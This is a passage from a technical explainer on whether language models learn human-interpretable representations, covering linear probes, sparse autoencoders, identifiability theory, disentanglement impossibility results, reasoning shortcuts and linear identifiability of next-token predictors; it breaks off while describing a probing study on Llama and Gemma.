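# Do language models learn human-interpretable representations? Probing and sparse-feature evidence set against non-identifiability

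## What it means for a representation to match human concepts

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. To do this, it first computes long lists of intermediate numbers. Training adjusts the network only to improve the probabilities, and nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers should represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out whether these numbers represent anything a person would recognise, such as the tense of a verb or the country a city is in.

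There is little obvious reason for a network's representations to match human concepts. Suppose F is 1 if the place a sentence mentions is in France and 0 if not, and L is 1 if the sentence is in French and 0 if not. At some stage of its computation, one network might represent these facts as the pair (F, L), and another as (F + L, L). If the later steps of the second network recover F by subtracting the second number from the first wherever they need it, both networks give the same predictions on every text, and a training objective that depends only on predictions scores them equally. A network could spread the past tense, or any other concept, over its coordinates in the same way.

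Yet researchers have repeatedly reported reading such concepts from the numbers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists findings that include word forms, plurals and the relation of a country to its capital in LLaMA2 7B, and the latitude and longitude of places in the LLaMA2 and Pythia families. How much these reports conflict with the argument about coordinates depends on what counts as reading a concept and when two representations count as the same.

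### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, the activation. The representation at that layer is the map from inputs to such vectors. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The final vector for a context x is its embedding, f(x). Every candidate next token y has a vector of its own, the unembedding g(y), and the dot product of the two is the token's score. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

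p(y given x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Only the scores matter here, and they don't change if one multiplies every f(x) by an invertible matrix and every g(y) by the inverse of its transpose. The formula describes only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying theorems based on it to earlier layers.

Those layers can similarly be expressed in different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) observe that every operation reads from the residual stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one can transform the stream and adjust all those matrices to compensate without changing the function. To check this, they applied a random rotation to a transformer whose normalisation step treats all directions alike. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 nats and changed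 by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

In trained models, some coordinates do behave differently from the rest. In a model with 1,280 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. They tentatively attribute these values to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well but had no such extreme values in the residual stream, so the values seem to be a by-product of training that prediction does not require.

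A concept here is a property that people can name and judge. Researchers mainly use two tools to look for concepts in activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from the activations of a frozen model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It needs no list of concepts beforehand. An SAE feature is one dictionary direction together with a number measuring how strongly it is present, and researchers try to name the features after training. The dictionary is large because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

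Both tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. It has a strong form (all features are directions) and a weak form (some are). Lee and colleagues hold that counterexamples have refuted the strong form, and that the weak form is so loose that almost nothing could refute it. One of their counterexamples is the days of the week, which GPT2-small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this circle is compatible with linearity if a feature may occupy a plane instead of a line, since the circle lies in a plane.

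Their larger complaint is that "direction" refers to different mathematical objects. A probe's weights are a rule for reading a concept from activations, whereas changing the concept displaces the activations. In the network that holds (F, L), the weights and the displacement coincide. The weights (1, 0) read F, and switching F from 0 to 1 moves the activation by (1, 0). In the network that holds (F + L, L), the same switch still moves the activation by (1, 0), but the weights that read F are (1, −1). Adding these weights to the activation to raise F by one would instead raise F by two and lower L by one. Under an invertible change of coordinates A, a displacement v becomes Av, while probe weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The two rules agree only if A preserves lengths and angles.

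Such a change of coordinates preserves lines, planes and the possibility of a linear readout, but not angles or distances. Yao and colleagues conclude that a quantity is a property of one parameterisation, not of the model, if rewriting the model's weights can change that quantity without changing the function the weights compute.

### Two senses of identifiability

Identifiability means that models producing the same distribution must have the same representation, up to a stated class of transformations. When that class is the invertible linear maps, the property is called linear identifiability. Whether two representations count as the same depends on the class chosen. The two networks in the France example have the same representation if linear maps are allowed, but different ones if only reordering the coordinates is allowed.

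Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two ideas that the literature had run together. Statistical identifiability concerns the agreement of training runs. Let f₁ and f₂ be the representations from any two parameter settings that both minimise the expected training loss. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a class H, within a tolerance ε, if there is always some h in H with

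‖f₁ − h(f₂)‖ ≤ ε.

Structural identifiability brings in u, the hidden factors that generated the data, and requires of every minimiser f that some h in H satisfy

‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε.

Representations can match across training runs, or they can match both across runs and with the world. The first idea comes from mathematical statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if distinct values of it give distinct distributions. The second goes back to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the distribution of the observed variables.

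Regression shows that a parameter can be identifiable even when the model is wrong. Suppose a curve generated some data and an analyst fits a straight line. Under the usual assumptions there is one best line, and everyone with enough data will find it, so its slope is statistically identifiable even though the line does not recover the curve. Separate runs can therefore agree on a wrong answer. But two representations that are both close to the true factors must also be close to each other, given a mild bound on the class H.

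Neither sense involves people. A model could recover the factors behind its data exactly, and its representation would still be foreign to users who didn't recognize those factors.

### Alignment with an observer's vocabulary

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define the match between a representation and human concepts in terms of the person interpreting it. They call this match alignment, in a sense unrelated to an AI system's values. They imagine someone with a display of the machine's variables and a knob for each concept she can name, such as the colour and the shape of an object in a picture. She turns a knob and watches the display. If she can work out which variable goes with which knob, she can give the variable the concept's name, and the name will mean what she takes it to mean.

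In the formal version each machine variable M has the form μ(G, N), where G is a single human concept and N is independent noise. Two conditions apply:

- D1: as long as G stays fixed, M does not change, even if someone forcibly changes the other concepts.
- D2: the function μ is monotonic on average over the noise, so that turning the knob up always moves M up, or always moves it down.

Each concept must have at least one variable. Several variables may represent the same concept, as when a machine stores a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

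D1 by itself is equivalent to disentanglement, meaning that each machine variable depends on at most one underlying factor. Marconato and colleagues show that this is too weak a condition for interpretability, although much earlier work had linked the two. For example, a variable could depend on temperature alone but on a shuffled scale, so that 10 degrees gives 0.7, 11 gives 0.1, 12 gives 0.9 and 13 gives 0.3. No information is lost, since a lookup table would recover every temperature. But a person who has seen the values for 10 to 12 degrees cannot guess the value for 13, or tell whether 0.5 means warm or cold. D2 rules out such scales, on which a linear probe would also do badly.

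Requiring a single coordinate to rise steadily with each concept also rules out some representations that people can understand. If the days of the week lie on a circle, no single coordinate rises steadily from Monday to Sunday, yet a person can easily follow the circle. A looser, block-wise definition allows a group of variables to represent a group of concepts jointly, as polar coordinates represent a position, provided that groups do not mix and the person can anticipate what a change will do. Which transformations a person can anticipate is a psychological question left to user studies.

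Marconato and colleagues insist that the vocabulary in the definition be the observer's own, because the causes of an observation often differ from the concepts people apply to it. A colour-blind viewer cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that help produce an image. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people judge its ripeness by its redness and know nothing of those processes. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which the patient may not understand. A representation that is aligned for one person could therefore be opaque to another.

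*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) also treats interpretability as relative to the user, but defines it in terms of inferences, whereas Marconato and colleagues define it in terms of variables. Under this definition, a function is interpretable to a user if running it and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the inputs and letting the user draw the conclusion. A function may meet this condition for some inputs and not others, so interpretability is a matter of degree. Marconato and colleagues likewise accept approximate alignment.

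Because of this relativity, a failed search for a concept may only mean that the searchers used the wrong vocabulary. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify stones as black or white from its activations were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes trained to classify them as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99%. People can understand both vocabularies, but only the second fitted the way the network encoded the board.

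### Readable, used, separate, reproducible

Most experiments on language models test one part of alignment, or something it leaves out, rather than the whole. The claim that a model "has" the concept *in France* therefore needs splitting into four. The concept is *readable* if a simple function, usually a linear probe, recovers it from activations. It is *used* if the model's output depends on it. It is *separate* if the variable that carries it does not also carry other concepts. It is *reproducible* if it would recur in another, equally good model.

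If a probe distinguishes French places from others with high accuracy, and does clearly better than the same probe on an untrained network (the random-weights baseline), the concept is readable from the activations. The model may still not use it. French place names have typical spellings, and an activation could retain enough of the spelling for a probe to identify the country even if no later layer uses that information. Only an intervention, a direct change to the activation, can reveal this. If the output stays the same when researchers erase or reverse what the probe reads, the prediction does not depend on it. Marconato and colleagues make a related distinction between alignment and faithfulness. An extracted variable can match a human concept well and still misrepresent how the model reaches its answer.

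Suppose the later layers depend on a variable m = 2F + L, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A cut at 1.5 recovers F without error, and raising m changes what the model writes about the place, so the concept is both readable and used. It is not separate, because translating the sentence into French raises m by 1 without changing the place, which violates D1. Someone who raises m to move a city to France may also get a reply in French. The linear representation hypothesis does not exclude such mixtures. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) states the hypothesis as z = Ac, where z is the representation, c is the list of concepts, and A is a matrix that may combine any number of concepts in one coordinate.

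High accuracy on labelled concepts does not guarantee that a representation matches human concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe image models whose variables received full supervision for the shape and size of a small figure. A classifier given only those variables could still predict, better than chance, which of two opposite corners the figure was nearer to. They call this concept leakage and prove that it cannot occur when the variables are aligned with human concepts.

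In the network that holds (F, L), each concept has its own coordinate, and later layers may use both. Retraining from another seed might produce a network that holds (F + L, L) and makes identical predictions. The first network did give each concept its own coordinate, but the second does not. A linear probe can still recover F from the second network, using the weights (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Whether a concept is reproducible therefore depends on whether the claim is about a coordinate, a probe's readout or an SAE feature.

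Real training runs differ in roughly this way. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured how far apart their representations remained after the best possible matching, as a fraction of the representation's overall diameter. Reordering the coordinates left an average error of 0.219. A rigid transformation (in essence a rotation) with a change of scale reduced the error to 0.150, and an arbitrary linear map reduced it to 0.131. Some of that improvement is automatic, since a linear map can do everything a reordering can and more. Still, the drop from 0.219 to 0.150 suggests that the two copies share much geometry that a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison misses. Because the errors are averages over whole activations, they don't show whether any particular concept, such as *in France*, belongs to the shared part.

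## Why correct outputs do not fix the internal representation

Let z₁ and z₂ be two independent factors that each follow a standard Gaussian (normal) distribution, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard Gaussians, although each mixes both factors equally.

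Suppose one program draws z₁ and z₂ at random and paints a circle, with z₁ setting its size and z₂ its brightness. Another program draws u₁ and u₂ at random, rotates them by 45 degrees, and paints a circle from the result in the same way. Both programs produce the same distribution of pictures, so no one can tell from the pictures alone which program made them, however many they collect.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes this as an old problem in multivariate statistics that disappears in linear models if the factors are not Gaussian. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1. The possible points then fill a square, which the rotation turns onto one corner. When u₁ is near its maximum, u₂ has to be near zero, so the two are no longer independent and the rotation can be detected in the data. *Nonlinear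 Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates the general result, Comon's theorem of 1994. If at most one factor is Gaussian, the only rotations and reflections that keep the components independent are those that reorder them or flip their signs.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover independent factors s from observations x = f(s) when the mixing function f is unknown. Comon's theorem shows that this is possible when f is linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999) that when f can be any nonlinear function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ in more than the order and scale of the factors.

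The Darmois construction is one way to produce a spurious solution. For example, it can replace a person's height with its percentile in the population, and her weight with its percentile among people of exactly her height. The second percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the first is, so the two are independent. Starting with weight gives a different pair that is also independent. Because the construction works for any two continuous variables, getting independent components from it is no evidence about what produced the variables. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that these components are generally still mixtures of the true sources, and that the construction yields independent components even when the true sources are dependent.

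Any one solution can be used to construct others. For example, points whose coordinates are two independent uniform variables fill a square evenly. We can draw a circle inside the square and rotate each point within it about the centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre. Each thin ring slides along itself, so areas don't change and the points still fill the square evenly. The new coordinates are again independent and uniform, but inside the circle each depends on both of the old ones. The angle can vary with distance in any smooth way, so there are infinitely many such solutions. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) gives the general rule that composing a solution with any map that preserves the distribution produces another solution.

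### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied this reasoning to disentanglement. Their theorem concerns a vector z of d > 1 factors whose density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)···p(z_d). It states that infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the support of z onto itself satisfy two conditions:

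- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u.
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u.

The first condition means that every new coordinate responds to every old factor, so f(z) is completely entangled with z. The second means that f(z) has the same distribution as z. The 45-degree rotation is enough to build such a map for two factors with any continuous distribution. The map converts each factor to its percentile and each percentile to the corresponding Gaussian value, rotates the pair of Gaussian values, and then reverses both conversions.

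Suppose a learning method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second generative model with factors f(z) produces exactly the same data, and the representation is completely entangled with respect to those factors. The method has only the data, which fit both models equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations without supervision is impossible unless both the learning method and the data have further structure. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

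To see what happens in practice, they also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. The models combined six objectives designed to encourage disentanglement, six strengths of each objective, 50 random seeds and seven image data sets. All had the same architecture, optimiser and number of latent variables (ten). Since the factors behind each image were known, they could score every model with six measures of disentanglement.

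On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor strength setting often beat one with a bad seed and a good setting. There was no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, since quantities such as reconstruction error did not consistently track disentanglement. Settings chosen for their high score under one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the measure stayed the same, and in 54.9% when both were redrawn at random.

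Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, including real images of a robotic arm, and reached the same conclusions. These were small image models, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. But the experiments show that ordinary training can produce entangled solutions, and that changing only the random seed can make a large difference to how disentangled a model's representation is.

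### What restores identifiability

The theorems assume that the functions are unrestricted and that the learner has only the observations. Dropping either assumption can make the factors identifiable.

Side information can rule out the rotation even in the Gaussian example. Suppose the data come from two recordings. In the first, z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1. In the second, z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ still has variance 1. The rotated coordinates are independent in the first recording, but their covariance in the second is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A learner who knows which recording each observation came from can therefore reject the rotated coordinates by requiring independence within both recordings.

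The recording label is an auxiliary variable, as is a class label, a time segment or an experimental condition. In 2020 Khemakhem, Kingma, Monti and Hyvärinen proved an identifiability result for variational autoencoders whose latent variables have a distribution that depends on an observed auxiliary variable. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) summarises such results as showing that the sources are identifiable, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if the auxiliary variable changes their distribution in sufficiently diverse ways. When that transformation is continuous and invertible, it must be always increasing or always decreasing, which is close to the monotonicity that Marconato and colleagues require for alignment.

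Restrictions on the mixing function can replace the auxiliary variable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that the sources are identifiable, again up to their order and a separate transformation of each, from assumptions about the mixing function alone, such as sparsity in how the sources influence the observations. Mild restrictions may be enough in practice. The unrestricted problem has infinitely many unrelated solutions, but in *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture*, a method that penalised irregular solutions approximately recovered two images from a real, moderately nonlinear mixture.

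In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only a chosen set of concepts rather than the whole generative process. In their framework, a basic concept is a direction a in a latent space, and an observation has the concept to degree b if its latent vector z satisfies a·z = b. The learner receives a general data set and others filtered by concept, such as only images of dark red objects. Under mild assumptions, n + 2 such data sets suffice to recover n basic concepts up to order, scale and shift. Most earlier results needed as many data sets as the latent space has dimensions, which is typically far more than n + 2.

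They suggest that foundation models (large models trained on broad data, including language models) in essence learn representations of this kind. Their theorem gives only limited support for this because it assumes that the concepts are linear in some latent space and needs data sorted by concept, whereas a language model trains on unsorted text. Text does contain other side information, since each context is paired with the next token. Under certain conditions, this pairing determines the final layer's representation up to an invertible linear map.

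Where identifiability fails, the theorems prove only that other solutions exist. They do not give the probability that training will reach one, so an aligned representation may be likely even though it is not guaranteed. Optimisers and architectures favour some functions over others, and Locatello and colleagues allow that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. A general bias towards simple functions might exclude an elaborate swirl, but it would not rule out the 45-degree rotation, which is about as simple as no rotation.

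### Labels and reasoning shortcuts

Research on neuro-symbolic models shows that labels often do not remove the ambiguity, even though a model seems to need the right concepts to answer questions about the world. In these models, a neural network extracts concepts from an input and an explicit rule turns the concepts into an answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys reasoning shortcuts, in which such a model gives accurate answers that obey the rule while its concepts are wrong.

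Suppose a model sees two handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd. It classifies each digit as odd or even, then applies the correct rule that the sum is odd exactly when one digit is odd and the other even. If the model labels every odd digit "even" and every even digit "odd", the errors cancel. Two odd digits are labelled as two even ones, whose sum is also even, and a mixed pair stays mixed. The model is right about every possible pair, so more data of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

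If the network must name the digit itself, from 0 to 9, it can be wrong in many more ways. Any relabelling that sends even digits to even digits and odd digits to odd ones still gives correct answers, and there are 5¹⁰ of these. Another 5¹⁰ relabellings exchange the two groups. In total, 19,531,250 ways of naming the digits answer every question correctly, but only one of them names every digit correctly. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) shows that the number of shortcuts can be much larger when the model must also learn the rule.

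Their experiments confirm that trained models fall into these shortcuts. They gave the correct rule to DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural network with probabilistic logic, and trained it on the odd-or-even task. Its answers had an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but its digit predictions scored only 0.43. When the task was to state the sum itself, the answers scored 0.98 and the digits 0.99. The labels in this second task determine the concepts because, when both digits are the same, each must be half the sum. Whether labels help therefore depends on how tightly the task constrains the concepts.

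A shortcut may cause no errors until the data change. Bortolotti and colleagues trained another model that had to learn its own rule, using pairs of digits that never had an even digit followed by an odd one. It scored 0.99 on pairs like those in training and 0.01 on even-odd pairs. A model could reach such a result by coding odd as 1 and even as 0, then subtracting the second code from the first. The difference is 1 for every mixed pair in the training data but −1 for even-odd pairs. Labelling all the concepts during training raised the score on even-odd pairs to 0.40, and supervising the rule as well raised it to 0.97.

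A probe can recover the correct concepts under some shortcuts but not others. If a network has swapped "odd" and "even", a probe trained on correct labels will recover the concept perfectly, because it only has to learn the new names. If the network has merged 4 and 6 into one concept, no probe applied to its concepts can separate them. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues make the same point about matching learned concepts to human annotations after training. The match can succeed when the learned concepts are the true ones reordered or individually relabelled, but not when the model has collapsed several into one.

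Marconato and colleagues' survey also considers taking concepts from foundation models. They expect pre-training to counteract shortcuts because it resembles two known remedies, direct supervision of concepts and training on many tasks that share them. For example, a model that matches huge numbers of images to captions probably has to separate colour from shape. They think it plausible that such models supply useful concepts in some domains, but the experiments they cite are less encouraging. Vision-language models sometimes fail to identify basic visual concepts. Language models prompted to invent concepts and write programs with them can produce poorly grounded symbols and still solve the task accurately. Whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is an open question, since the existing theory covers only models with a separate concept extractor and rule.

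### The symmetries of a transformer

Suppose one layer of any network computes h = A(x) and the next computes B(h). For any invertible function φ, the first layer could instead compute φ(A(x)), and the second could undo φ before applying B. The output would be the same for every input, even if φ were one of the completely entangling maps in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. The argument requires layers flexible enough to compute φ and its inverse in addition to A and B.

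The layers of a real transformer have limited width and a fixed form, so they cannot compensate exactly for every recoding φ. Layers also add to the residual stream, so a recoding that persists through the network must satisfy φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b). The only continuous functions that do so are linear. A transformer could still apply a nonlinear recoding at a particular layer, but neighbouring layers would have to use capacity to create and undo it.

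Some changes to a network's weights, called exact symmetries, leave every output unchanged. The simplest is reordering the neurons in a layer. A feed-forward layer computes Vσ(Wx + b), where W and V are weight matrices, b is a vector of offsets and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately. Reordering the rows of W, the entries of b and the columns of V in the same way does not change the result. A layer with m neurons therefore has m! equivalent arrangements, and neuron 12 in one training run need not correspond to neuron 12 in another.

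Rotating the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues tested, is another exact symmetry if the normalisation step allows it. Root-mean-square normalisation divides the stream by a multiple of its length, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Moving the gains into the matrices that read from the stream leaves a division that depends only on length, which a rotation does not change, so the surrounding matrices can compensate for the rotation exactly. Layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. One can either use only rotations that leave this direction unchanged, or first move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, after which any rotation works. A map that stretches the stream would make the normalisation divide different tokens by the wrong amounts. Without normalisation, any invertible linear map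 would work.

Rotation preserves linear readouts and angles, so it is a much milder problem for claims about concepts than an arbitrary recoding. It undermines only claims about particular coordinates of the residual stream.

Neurons inside a feed-forward layer, however, cannot be freely rotated, because σ acts on each one separately. If σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, applying it to the pair (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first and then applying ReLU gives about (1.41, 0). Because the results differ, one cannot rotate the neurons and compensate in the surrounding matrices. One can still reorder the neurons or, with ReLU, multiply a neuron's input by a positive factor and divide its output by the same factor, but the neurons' axes are otherwise generally fixed.

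However, fixed axes need not each represent a single concept. The network described earlier represents F (the place is in France) and L (the sentence is in French) as the pair (F + L, L). Neither number is ever negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. One network's feed-forward layer could have neurons for F and L, while another's could have neurons for F + L and L, and the next matrix could recover F from either pair. Both networks would give the same output for every text, even though no reordering or rescaling turns one pair of neurons into the other.

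## What next-token prediction does determine

Those two networks represent the same facts differently, but an invertible linear map turns either representation into the other. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves, for a family of models that includes BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, that if two models make identical predictions, then under a mild condition their final-layer representations differ by at most such a map. The impossibility theorems for unsupervised learning do not rule this out, because every context is paired with a next token and each token's score is a dot product.

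### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Let two models have embeddings f(x) and f′(x) and unembeddings g(y) and g′(y), all with d dimensions, and suppose they give every token the same probability in every context. Dividing the probability of a token y by that of a reference token y₀ cancels the sum in the softmax formula. The logarithm of the ratio is then a difference between two scores:

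log [p(y given x) / p(y₀ given x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The probabilities are the same in both models, so the score differences are too:

f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

One such equation cannot fix the d coordinates of f′(x), but every token in the vocabulary supplies another. Choose d tokens besides y₀. Let their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) be the columns of a matrix D, and let the second model's difference vectors for the same tokens be the columns of D′. The d equations become

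D′ᵀ f′(x) = Dᵀ f(x)

and if D and D′ are invertible,

f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (D′ᵀ)⁻¹Dᵀ.

The same A works for every context, since D and D′ contain only unembeddings. By a similar argument, the second model's unembedding differences are (A⁻¹)ᵀ times the first's. Only differences matter because adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all the scores in a context by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

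For example, suppose a two-dimensional model has three tokens with unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a context with embedding (2, 1), their scores are 0, 2 and 1. A second model makes the same predictions with unembeddings (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). Its embedding (a, b) for that context must satisfy a − b = 2 and b = 1, so it is (3, 1). The matrix A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the same map that turns (F, L) into (F + L, L). If the first model also has a token with unembedding (1, 3), that token's unembedding in the second is (1, 2). In this context, its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 in the first model and 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 in the second.

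The proof requires d linearly independent difference vectors, which is known as the diversity condition. A model needs at least d + 1 tokens to meet it. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of roughly a thousand. The unembeddings could still all lie in a smaller subspace, but Roeder and colleagues argue that random initialisation makes this practically impossible. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer fails the condition. It has at most nine linearly independent differences, so its predictions constrain at most nine dimensions of the representation and leave at least 503 free.

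The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Roeder and colleagues tested what happens without these conditions by training two word-prediction models with two-dimensional representations on the same corpus. The two models' representations looked different, but a linear map fitted after training brought them close together. In the experiments, agreement up to a linear map improved with more data, larger networks and further training.

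This result establishes statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability. As *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes, the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, but not to the factors that generated the data. The proof doesn't involve human concepts, and theorems that connect representations to the probabilities of concepts need further assumptions about how text is generated.

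### What a linear map preserves

The theorem is not stated in terms of concepts, but it determines which claims about concepts at the final layer must be true of every equivalent model if they are true of one.

| Claim about the final layer | Carries over? | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read a concept | Yes | The weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give the same readout as w did |
| Two differences between embeddings are parallel | Yes | A multiplies both differences, so one remains the same multiple of the other |
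| A set of embeddings lies in a plane | Yes | A sends planes to planes |
| Two directions are orthogonal | No | (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71 |
| One embedding is longer than another | No | (1.2, 0) is longer than (0, 1) before the example's A and shorter after it |
| The first coordinate tracks F alone | No | The first coordinate becomes F + L |

A probe's best possible accuracy is therefore the same in both models. The fitted probes may still differ a little, because training often penalises large weights and A changes their size. A also turns a circle of weekdays into an ellipse, where the days stay in order but are no longer evenly spaced.

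Cosine similarities are not consequences of the predictions, and neither are statements about which words are a given word's nearest neighbours.

### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that have different widths or lack diversity. Suppose every unembedding in a three-dimensional model has 0 as its third coordinate. If the embedding for some context is (2, 1, h), a token with the unembedding (1, 3, 0) scores 5 whatever h is. A two-dimensional model with the embedding (2, 1) can make the same predictions. Because h can vary with the context in any way, there may be no linear map from the smaller model's embeddings to the larger model's.

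Theorem 5 of Marconato and colleagues covers such cases by first discarding the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that don't affect score differences. Two models make the same predictions if and only if the remaining parts have equal dimension and are related by a compatible pair of invertible linear maps, one for embeddings and one for unembeddings. The paper calls this shared dimension the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of a table of score differences with a row for every context and a column for every token, so it depends only on the distribution.

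A probe can mislead if it reads the discarded part. In the three-dimensional model, h might be 1 whenever the text mentions a place in France and 0 otherwise. A probe would then read this concept perfectly, even though the output does not depend on h and an equivalent two-dimensional model might not encode the concept at all. The diversity condition rules this out because it leaves nothing to discard.

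Their main application is to relational linearity, which concerns a context s followed by a query q. The context might be "All roads lead to Rome" and the query "What is the written language?" In the simplest version, the model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix B and a vector c such that, for every context s,

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + c.

The general definition requires this only within a subspace chosen to suit the possible answers. Taking the dot product with an answer's unembedding g(y) gives

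f(s followed by q)·g(y) = f(s)·(Bᵀg(y)) + c·g(y).

The left side is the score of the answer "English" after the question, and the right side is a linear probe applied to the sentence without the question. If the equation holds, such a probe can reproduce the model's answer probabilities exactly.

Now take an equivalent model with f′ = A f. Multiplying the definition by A gives

f′(s followed by q) = (ABA⁻¹) f′(s) + Ac,

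which has the same form, so the second model also represents the query linearly. Their Theorem 14 proves this for the general definition, and for models without diversity, provided the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect scores. For any given query, then, relational linearity holds in all the equivalent models or in none of them.

This makes relational linearity a property of the distribution, but the theorem does not identify the queries for which it holds. The theorem would be true whether every model represented the tense of a sentence linearly or none did. The definition also does not require the strings to be meaningful. Marconato and colleagues leave open why linear properties arise.

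Parallel differences between unembeddings have a similar translation into probabilities. In a model that satisfies diversity, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when, for some fixed nonzero β and every context s,

log [p(easy given s) / p(easiest given s)] = β log [p(lucky given s) / p(luckiest given s)].

A context where the grammar calls for a superlative would shift both ratios. But the equation must also hold in contexts about lotteries or exams, so real text probably satisfies it only approximately.

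Without diversity, vectors need to be parallel only within the part that affects scores. Yet researchers often find parallel differences by plotting principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the irrelevant parts were large, they would dominate those plots. Marconato and colleagues infer that these parts are small in practice, even though models could make equal predictions without this being so. They suggest that the models' widths may happen to satisfy diversity, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours solutions with small irrelevant parts.

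### A test on Llama and Gemma

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, looked for relational linearity in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used four sets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 sentences, with one question per set: which of 20 languages the sentence is in, what tense it is in, whether it states an opinion or a fact, and whether it is true. They asked the model the question about each sentence and recorded the probabilities it gave to the allowed answers. They trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the model's activation for the sentence without the question. As a control, they trained the same probe on shuffled activations.

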